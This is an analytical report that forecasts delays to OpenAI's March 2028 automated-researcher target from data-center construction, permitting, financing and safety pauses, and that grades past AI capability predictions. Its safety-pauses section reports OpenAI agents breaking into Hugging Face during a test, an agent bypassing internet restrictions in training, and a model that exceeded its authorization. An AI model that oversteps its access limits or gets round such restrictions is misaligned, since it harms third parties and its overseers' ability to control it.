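Suppose a company is waiting for ten sites, each with an 80% chance of opening on time. If the sites are independent, the chance that all ten open on time is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

In practice, the sites compete for the same transformers, electricians and permits. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance of a shortage that affects every site, and that each site has a 50% chance of opening on time if it happens and a 90% chance if it doesn't. A single site still has an 80% chance overall, because 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.8. But the chances for the whole group are very different from what they would be if the sites' delays were independent.

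| | Independent sites | Possible shared shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of late sites | 2 | 2 |
| All ten on time | 11% | 26% |
| Five or more late | 3% | 16% |

A shared cause makes it more likely that no sites are lost in a year, and also that many are. A forecaster who assumes the sites are independent would underestimate the chance of losing none, and would put the chance of losing half at a fifth of its true value.

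OpenAI's sites have a lot in common. Oracle is involved in Abilene, Shackelford County and Project Jupiter, and three of the campuses OpenAI needs are in Texas. If half of the 6.5 GW OpenAI has to add in 2027 were missing at year's end, its target would move to September 2028. With ten equal sites and the invented chances above, the risk of that is 16% if delays are correlated and 3% if they are independent. Correlation leaves the middle estimate at July but makes September or later much more likely.

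### Past projects had less competition

Developers started building 38 GW of American data centers in the year before November 2026, twice the previous year's total, according to Cleanview. Cleanview also notes that a data center opening today reflects a decision made two years ago. Current realization rates are therefore based on projects that ordered equipment and hired contractors when there was less competition for both.

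If the extra competition lengthens the typical delay by half, from four months to six, the estimate moves to September 2028. That increase is a guess, and the faster builds that SynMax found are evidence against it, but most of those sites were due in 2025 and avoided the latest rush.

Records of finished projects also leave out abandoned ones. The dams that Flyvbjerg and Budzier studied and the IT projects in the later paper were all complete, because an abandoned project has no final overrun to measure. Suppose developers announce 100 campuses and abandon 30, the share in the Federal Reserve's data. When 50 have opened, that is half of those announced but 71% of the 70 that will ever open. The median delay for all announced campuses is therefore the 71st percentile of delays among finished ones, which is longer than the median for finished ones.

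Counts of troubled projects can't always correct for this. RegLayer, a company that tracks regulation, counted at least 47 large data centers that were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. That total doesn't separate delayed projects from those withdrawn or blocked, so it doesn't give an abandonment rate.

If OpenAI's suppliers abandon 10% of the 6.5 GW and deliver the rest four months late, the target moves to August 2028, or to November if they abandon 30%. The 10% figure is more plausible because most of this capacity should already be under construction.

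### A site with power may not have working chips

A campus can reach 1 GW of power capacity before it has enough working chips to use it. A memory shortage may delay the chips, or they may arrive before the building is ready.

Amazon has had the second problem. Business Insider reported in October 2026 that Amazon was holding some Nvidia equipment in warehouses because some data centers lacked the power to run it. Singh (2026) reports in *Explained* that Amazon expected about $5 billion of server racks in August and about $3 billion more each month. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* cautions that the racks are not necessarily all idle, and quotes Amazon as calling it "best business practice" to keep finished hardware near where it will be used. Early delivery does remove one possible cause of delay once the power arrives.

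One of these racks holds 72 GPUs and can draw up to 142 kW. In August, Amazon and Nvidia announced plans to install two million more GPUs in 2027 and 2028. In racks of this kind, those GPUs would need up to about 3.9 GW before cooling (2,000,000 ÷ 72 × 142 kW). Some of them may be newer models with different power needs.

Chips may also be unable to run even when the building has power. Singh uses the term "dark GPUs" for chips that have been bought but can't run, and lists unfinished buildings and poor system design among the causes. In a large training run, chips must constantly exchange results, so one network fault can hold up thousands of working chips.

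Few measurements exist of how long this stage takes. Among the six Texas AI data centers that Rosenberg and colleagues studied, the typical site began computing as soon as it drew power, but the slowest quarter took nearly two years or more to start.

If a quarter of OpenAI's additions had power but no working chips at the end of 2027, the company would have 10.4 GW in use instead of 12. The formula for missing compute gives a delay of three months. Adding that to the four months for late buildings would move the target to October 2028. The extra delay would be shorter if OpenAI's plan already allows for slow installation. Six sites are too few to show whether a quarter is typical.

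### Training and testing can overrun too

Once the chips work, OpenAI has to train the system, test it and decide whether to use it. The July estimate allows three months for this.

A longer allowance wouldn't change the discount if OpenAI had planned for it. If the company knew it needed six months, it would plan to have enough compute by the end of September 2027, and buildings that opened four months late would still move the target from March to July. Each month that OpenAI hadn't planned for would add a month to the delay.

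Such overruns can be large, judging by software projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a study of 106 projects at one company that took, on average, twice as long as estimated. If training and testing took six months instead of a planned three, the target would move to October 2028. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI has trained many models and may estimate this stage better than it estimates construction.

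### Governors who want a pause

A state can stop a data center project that already has money, land and equipment. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* counts nine states where, after the November 2026 elections, the governor or governor-elect had promised or already imposed a pause on new data centers. Those states have 158.6 GW of planned capacity, or 41% of the American total, including 88.4 GW in Texas. KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* reports that Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centers, counted 12 winning candidates for governor who support bans or moratoriums.

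Developers may not lose 41% of their plans to these pledges, because most of the candidates promised to pause new construction until their states had written new rules, and the 56.7 GW under construction nationwide is less exposed. Some governors will also need help from Republicans, who still control the Texas Senate and both chambers in Ohio. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, wants a moratorium that ends when data centers meet conditions such as bringing their own energy, but she hasn't said whether she would impose it by executive order.

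On-site gas plants are more vulnerable to delay than their short delivery times suggest, because each one needs an air permit, often from an office that the governor controls. Projects that include on-site gas account for 56.1 GW of the planned capacity in the nine states, and 45 GW of that is in Texas. The governor's audit had already held up approvals in the Texas grid queue, and a pause on air permits would remove developers' main way around that queue.

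Cleanview reports that OpenAI's entire planned pipeline is in states whose new governors backed a pause. On election night, county officials in Georgia, one of those states, postponed a decision on the site plan for OpenAI's 3.2 GW Project Camellia. Little of the pipeline's capacity would have opened by March 2028, so the elections have little direct effect on the July estimate.

Pauses could still make a shortfall last longer, because OpenAI would have fewer new sites to catch up with. If pauses cut compute growth after 2027 from 1.8x to 1.5x a year, the six-month delay from missing half of the 2027 additions becomes nine months, and the target moves to December 2028.

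### Project Jupiter's missing permit

Project Jupiter shows that a campus can be nearly built and still have no opening date. In October 2026, more than 4,000 workers were on the site and the data center buildings were almost finished, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026). The land set aside for the power plant was empty except for a truck carrying sample equipment from Bloom Energy. Oracle expects the plant to need 7,000 of Bloom's fuel cells, and construction can't start without an air permit.

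The fuel supply is also uncertain. New Mexico first refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land, then asked for a new federal environmental review. A dozen other states have urged federal regulators to approve the pipeline quickly.

The permit has taken longer at almost every step:

1. The state planned a public hearing for September 2026.
2. In August, New Mexico's Supreme Court paused the process for almost a month after environmental groups complained that it was unfair.
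3. The hearing officer moved the hearing to 7 December. By then, new modeling requested by the state had shown pollutant concentrations twice as high as before.
4. Oracle announced changes to the power plant in October, which it said would cut emissions by about 35%. State lawyers responded that the application was "not ready for primetime".
5. On 3 November, the state and the developers asked to cancel the December hearing. The state couldn't say how long its review would take.

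The fifth step probably moves the decision into the term of governor-elect Deb Haaland, according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026). She plans to order a pause on large data centers on her first day in office. A few months of delay at Jupiter gave time for an election. Flyvbjerg compares a project's duration to an open window, because a longer project gives more time for something to go wrong.

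Oracle's force majeure notice to the developer seeks relief from rent payments if construction delays affect the planned 2028 opening, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*. Oracle says it isn't leaving the project, so the notice is weak evidence that Jupiter will fail, but it shows that Oracle considers a costly delay likely enough to prepare for.

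The July estimate doesn't depend on Jupiter opening by March 2028, but OpenAI's own plan might, since Oracle was still telling investors in June 2026 to expect the first deliveries in early 2027. If the 12 GW includes 1 GW from Jupiter that doesn't arrive, the target moves about two months, to September 2028.

### Lenders have become more careful

New builders depend on borrowed money, which became harder to get in the autumn of 2026. Hindustan Times, citing the Financial Times, reports that one of CoreWeave's bonds fell to a price at which investors see a serious risk of default. Another, a $1.1 billion bond tied to a site in Virginia, lost about 5% of its value within three weeks of its sale. When a company's existing bonds fall, it usually has to offer a higher interest rate on new ones.

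Several companies still need far more money than they have raised. Nebius estimates that its planned 5 GW will cost about $250 billion, and in September it had financing for roughly 1 GW. SB Energy needs $174 billion to meet its commitments, largely to OpenAI, and has postponed the stock market listing that would have raised part of it. Larger companies have more ways to pay, but even Amazon's free cash flow was negative $7.6 billion over the year to June 2026, mainly because of spending on property and equipment.

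If a lack of money kept SB Energy's Milam County campus and the smaller Ohio site from opening in time, OpenAI could lose 1.5 GW, leaving it with 10.5 GW instead of 12. Its target would then slip by almost three more months, to October 2028. Losing all of that capacity is a pessimistic case, because both sites already have construction under way or contracts in place.

### Safety pauses

A discount based on equipment backlogs leaves out delays that occur when a company decides to pause training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. For two weeks afterwards, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also paused some of its higher-risk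 training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI began a second pause, with no fixed end, after an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions on 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models that involved tools. It planned to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

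A two-week pause delays the target by half a month at most. If OpenAI lost six weeks of training a year between December 2026 and March 2028, it would lose about 1.7 months, which would move the estimate to September 2028. The six weeks figure is an assumption, because one summer and autumn is too short a period to estimate a yearly rate from.

A pause can also delay a company by less time than the pause lasts. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the company's other models took up most of the computing power Astra had been using. If a pause happens while OpenAI is already waiting for a building, the two delays partly overlap.

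OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision delayed only the release, since the model already existed. OpenAI could likewise have an automated researcher by March 2028 without releasing it.

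But a model that exceeds its authority is a particular problem for this target, because an automated researcher has to work for long periods with little supervision. OpenAI might have a capable enough system and still not trust it to do the job. The date would then depend on how long it takes to make the system reliable, which we can't estimate from construction records.

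## How have companies' own capability dates turned out?

Of ten dated capability claims by AI companies or their employees, four came true, four did not, and outsiders can't judge the other two. For two of the four that came true, the evidence is the company's own assessment. In the few cases where claims can be compared with construction timelines, late construction doesn't explain the missed capability dates, but those cases are a poor test of whether late construction matters.

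### Ten claims whose dates have passed

Each claim in the table below came from an AI company, its head or one of its researchers. By the end of November 2026, either its date had passed or the event had happened. Six of the claims appear in *2025 in AI predictions* by Taylor, who collects public predictions every year and grades those that are due. Two more come from a talk by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). The other two, OpenAI's claim about an AI research intern and Mark Zuckerberg's about an AI mid-level engineer, are included because they are well known.

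This selection probably makes the companies' record look worse than it is. Taylor calls her list a convenience sample and warns that people who make notable near-term predictions tend to expect impressive AI soon. Famous misses are also easier to find than successes that got little attention. Amodei said in the talk that around 2019 he and his colleagues predicted that AI models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code within five years. Both happened, but his recollection can't count as a success without the original dated wording.

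Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined one of Amodei's claims in detail. Other verdicts come from Taylor, test results or the companies.

| Claim | Due | Outcome | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic, 2025: models will work autonomously "for full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | Met early | METR's tests |
| OpenAI, 2025: AI will be "capable of making very small discoveries" | 2026 | Met | No formal judge, but a result from Anthropic fits |
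| OpenAI, October 2025: "an automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | Met on its own definition | OpenAI |
| Amodei, March 2025, on models reaching a higher risk level: "We may actually hit that this year" | End of 2025 | Met on its own definition | Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025: "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed | Taylor, Redwood Research |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may be "writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Missed | Anthropic's own figures |
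| Elon Musk, 2024: AI will "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed | Taylor |
| Victor Taelin, founder of Higher Order Company, 2024: the company "will have AGI by end of 2025" | End of 2025 | Missed | Taylor |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025: AI will probably be able to act as a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | Too vague to judge | Nobody |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025: AI will write "most of the code" for Meta's own work on coding agents | October 2026 | Unknown outside Meta | Nobody |

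Amodei said "may" in two of his three claims. The table records only whether each event happened, because counting hedged claims as successes when they come true but excusing them when they don't would make his record look better than it is. But saying that something may happen isn't promising that it will, so a miss on a hedged claim is weaker evidence of overconfidence than Musk's misses.

The risk level was AI Safety Level 3, Anthropic's category for models that could, for example, let an unskilled person do weapons work that now takes a PhD in virology. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, confirms the upgrade in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Anthropic raised the risk level as a precaution, without having established that its model was that capable.

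Four of the eight claims with a verdict came true. Even if they had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 16% to 84%. None was made more than two years before its target date, while OpenAI set its March 2028 date for an automated AI researcher 29 months in advance.

### Did AI write 90% of the code?

Amodei made his best-known claim on 10 March 2025, saying "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do and how to design it. Whether his prediction came true depends heavily on whose code he meant, which he didn't say.

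Redwood Research gave him the benefit of the doubt by considering only Anthropic. A little over seven months after the talk, it estimated that AI was writing about 50% of the lines that Anthropic's staff merged, meaning added to code that colleagues use or that might go into a product. A minority of teams had reached 90%. With short, single-use scripts included, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

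Redwood Research expected the 90% level to take 9 to 15 months instead of three to six. At 14 months, in May 2026, Anthropic put the AI-written share of merged code at more than 80%. In a footnote, Anthropic describes this figure as conservative because its system for attributing code has gaps and some of the remaining code was auto-generated rather than typed by a person. It adds that its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but that those estimates include scripts and experimental code.

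Amodei was slow to concede the miss. In September 2025 he put the share at "70, 80, 90%". The next month he told Salesforce head Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, and Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research was more concerned about this than about the overoptimistic date. A reader who relied only on the first part of Amodei's answer would have counted the prediction as correct.

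The claim looks worse for software in general. Fortune (2026) reports much lower shares outside the leading AI companies, such as about 30% at Microsoft in April 2025. When The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but 25% is far below the predicted 90%. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) suggests that 90% of new lines may well have been AI-generated a year after the talk, but it gives no count.

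His further claim, that AI might write essentially all code by March 2026, came true only for some individuals. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. Two months after the deadline, the company-wide share of code written by AI was just over 80%.

Even a clear success would have been weak evidence of how much faster engineers work. Redwood Research guessed that AI could write 90% of the code without doubling engineers' productivity, because it makes large amounts of low-value code easy to produce.

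### What the research intern still needed help with

In October 2025, OpenAI announced its goal of building an AI research intern, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described as a system that would significantly accelerate human research, according to The Decoder. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared the goal met "according to our measurements" and, in the same post, published the definition it had judged itself by. The post gives no pass mark, such as a success rate below which the goal would have counted as missed.

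The measurements come from OpenAI's records of how its researchers use coding agents. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent succeeded, leaving out tasks whose outcome it couldn't determine. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention, and the definition covers longer tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

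People also made most of the decisions. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. Researchers set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue, and people decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) similarly argues that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

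None of this contradicts OpenAI's definition, which describes a system working "under human direction". It is less certain whether the intern meets Pachocki's original description. OpenAI says its staff broadly have the impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research, but warns that overall progress probably won't increase as fast as its measures of code and experiments. If OpenAI judges the automated researcher the same way in 2028, it could conclude that it met that date too, while outsiders disagree about whether it did.

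### AI that matches people

In 2024, Musk claimed that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. Taylor graded the claim "mostly false", but noted that it is hard to evaluate because AI's abilities are uneven. A system can beat every human at one task and fail at another that most people find easy.

In 2025 Musk made a similar claim with a later date. He said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and otherwise would come "next year for sure", which means by 31 December 2026. In about a year, his outer date had moved a year later. If a date keeps moving like this, no fixed discount can correct it, because the predicted event never gets any closer.

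Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that his company and others would probably have an AI in 2025 that could act as a sort of mid-level engineer. He didn't specify a test. AI systems were writing large amounts of code by the end of 2025, but a mid-level engineer also has to understand what colleagues need and take responsibility for the result. His later claim about AI writing most of the code is easier to check, but only Meta can do the count.

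Taelin's claim was far more precise. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical proofs) as competently as he can, and he was willing to bet up to $100,000. His test was clear enough to count the claim as a miss, while Zuckerberg's claim is too vague to score. Simply counting misses can therefore penalize the people who make the most useful predictions.

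Another large claim is almost due. Anthropic has said it expects "powerful AI", with abilities at least equal to those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave its own, more precise version of this claim around a 6% chance of coming true.

### Claims that proved too cautious

Schrittwieser expected AI models to manage a full working day by mid-2026, and they did so several months early. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could handle software tasks that take people 12 hours, about a year after an earlier model had managed tasks of an hour and a half. METR put a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. These are 50% time horizons, meaning the models are expected to succeed about half the time on tasks of that length, so anyone who needed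 a model to do a day's work reliably would have had to wait longer.

OpenAI's expectation of "very small discoveries" in 2026 also looks modest now. In April, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, but the discovery was at least as large as OpenAI had in mind.

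The claims that came true early were about tasks of a stated length or a modest result. Most of the claims that missed their dates were about AI writing nearly all code or matching every human ability. Ten claims are too few to establish a pattern, but an automated AI researcher is closer to the claims that missed, especially if it has to run whole projects.

### How AI 2027 compares with reality

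Independent forecasts provide another check. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and then rapidly improves itself. The scenario includes enough numbers to compare with what happened, and in early 2026 its forecasters graded it with a pace ratio, which is 1 if real progress matches the scenario's pace and 0.5 if it is half as fast.

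In a simplified example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* was published in April 2025. The scenario had a leading company reaching $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI was worth that much in October, six months after publication, so its value grew at about a third (2 ÷ 6) of the predicted pace.

Other measures did better or worse:

- OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.
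- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of 85%.
- The time horizon at 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they had published, which contained an error.
- Growth in compute was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest single training run.

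The AI Futures Project averaged across categories of prediction and put the overall pace at roughly 65% of what was predicted. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, largely because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute. One of the lowest scores was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting level, rather than because growth had been slow.

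A few months later, the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario and found that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, with 75% as its working figure. Part of the rise from 65% may reflect a change in method rather than faster progress, because the second grading left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, on which reality had been far behind, and the late-2025 compute predictions.

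Other forecasters have erred in both directions. Epoch AI found that they overestimated AI progress in 2025. In one survey, respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best result was 81%. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenues by a factor of about two. The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. The choice of forecasters may explain some of the difference between these findings, since Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores.

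Errors in construction dates are much more consistent in direction than errors in capability dates. Large data centers rarely open well before their announced dates, but an AI benchmark score can exceed a forecast by a wide margin. A reader who automatically pushes back every capability date will therefore sometimes adjust in the wrong direction.

### How a pace ratio becomes a discount

A pace ratio stretches the whole period between the day a claim is made and the day it falls due:

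new date = start date + (announced date − start date) ÷ pace

At 75% of the planned pace, a target three years away takes 3 ÷ 0.75 = 4 years. The AI Futures Project applies this formula to what it calls an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. The scenario started in April 2025 (2025.25), and the planned date is the beginning of 2027, 1.75 years later. At 75% of the planned pace, the date becomes 2025.25 + 1.75 ÷ 0.75 = 2027.6, or mid-2027. At 60%, it becomes early 2028.

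This discount is larger for targets that are further away. If progress runs at 75% of the predicted pace, a target one year away slips by four months and a target three years away slips by a year. A four-month building delay moves every target by at most four months. Readers can also apply the pace discount without information about chips or buildings, so it is an alternative to a lead-time discount when nobody knows how much compute a capability requires.

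For OpenAI's March 2028 target, the result depends on whether the stretching starts in October 2025, when OpenAI set the date, or in September 2026, which assumes that the intern arrived on time and only the remaining 18 months are in doubt.

| Pace | Counting from October 2025 | Counting from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | June 2028 | May 2028 |
| 75% | January 2029 | September 2028 |
| 65% | July 2029 | January 2029 |

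The last column is for readers who accept OpenAI's verdict on the intern. At 75%, it gives a date two months after the July 2028 estimate based on construction delays. Adding the two delays would be a mistake, because a compute shortage may be one reason progress is slower than planned.

The ratio is the weak point because it measures how optimistic *AI 2027* was, and OpenAI's managers may be more or less optimistic. OpenAI says it progressed towards the intern at 100% of the pace it had predicted. If AI took 9 to 15 months to reach 90% of merged code, as Redwood Research expected, rather than the six Amodei predicted, progress was only 40% to 67% as fast as he claimed. The AI Futures Project also assumes in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates leave out pauses for safety or politics.

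### Did capability dates slip when construction dates did?

Discounting a company's capability date because of infrastructure lead times assumes that construction delays also delay the capability. OpenAI and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, are the best cases for comparison because both have given dates for infrastructure and for capabilities.

| Company | Construction | Capability |
|---|---|---|
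| OpenAI | Abilene passed 1 GW about four months late, around November 2026 | Research intern on time in September 2026, by its own measurements |
| xAI | Colossus 1 opened within months in 2024; Colossus 2 reached 1 GW two to four months late, in spring 2026 | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025: missed |

OpenAI's construction slipped, but its capability date held. The company declared the goal met on time even though it had paused some of its training for two weeks that summer. The intern never depended on the last buildings at Abilene, however. The hundreds of thousands of GPUs Sam Altman had specified for it would need perhaps 0.6 GW, and OpenAI already had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The goal's flexible definition also made the date easier to meet.

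Musk's capability date and xAI's date for Colossus 2 to reach 1 GW both slipped. The capability date came first, so the delay at Colossus 2 can't explain why it was missed. Musk's claim was also about AI in general, not only xAI's models, and he didn't say how much compute it required. Similarly, Amodei's six months ended in September 2025, four months before Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, was due to reach 1 GW.

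The grading of *AI 2027* supports the same conclusion for the industry as a whole. Compute growth mostly kept pace with the scenario in 2025, but several measures of capability fell behind it. Something other than late construction must have caused much of that gap, such as forecasters expecting too much from a given amount of compute. The AI Futures Project also estimates, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. That estimate fits the lead-time view better, though companies may have had the chips they planned for without using them for the larger runs that the scenario expected.

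Two companies are too few to show whether late construction delays capabilities. If it did so half the time, two independent cases would still both show no visible effect one time in four. A proper test would need a company that states in advance how much compute a capability requires, and a record of whether it got that compute on time. OpenAI came close with the intern, but it could already supply the amount it named. It has named no amount for the automated researcher.
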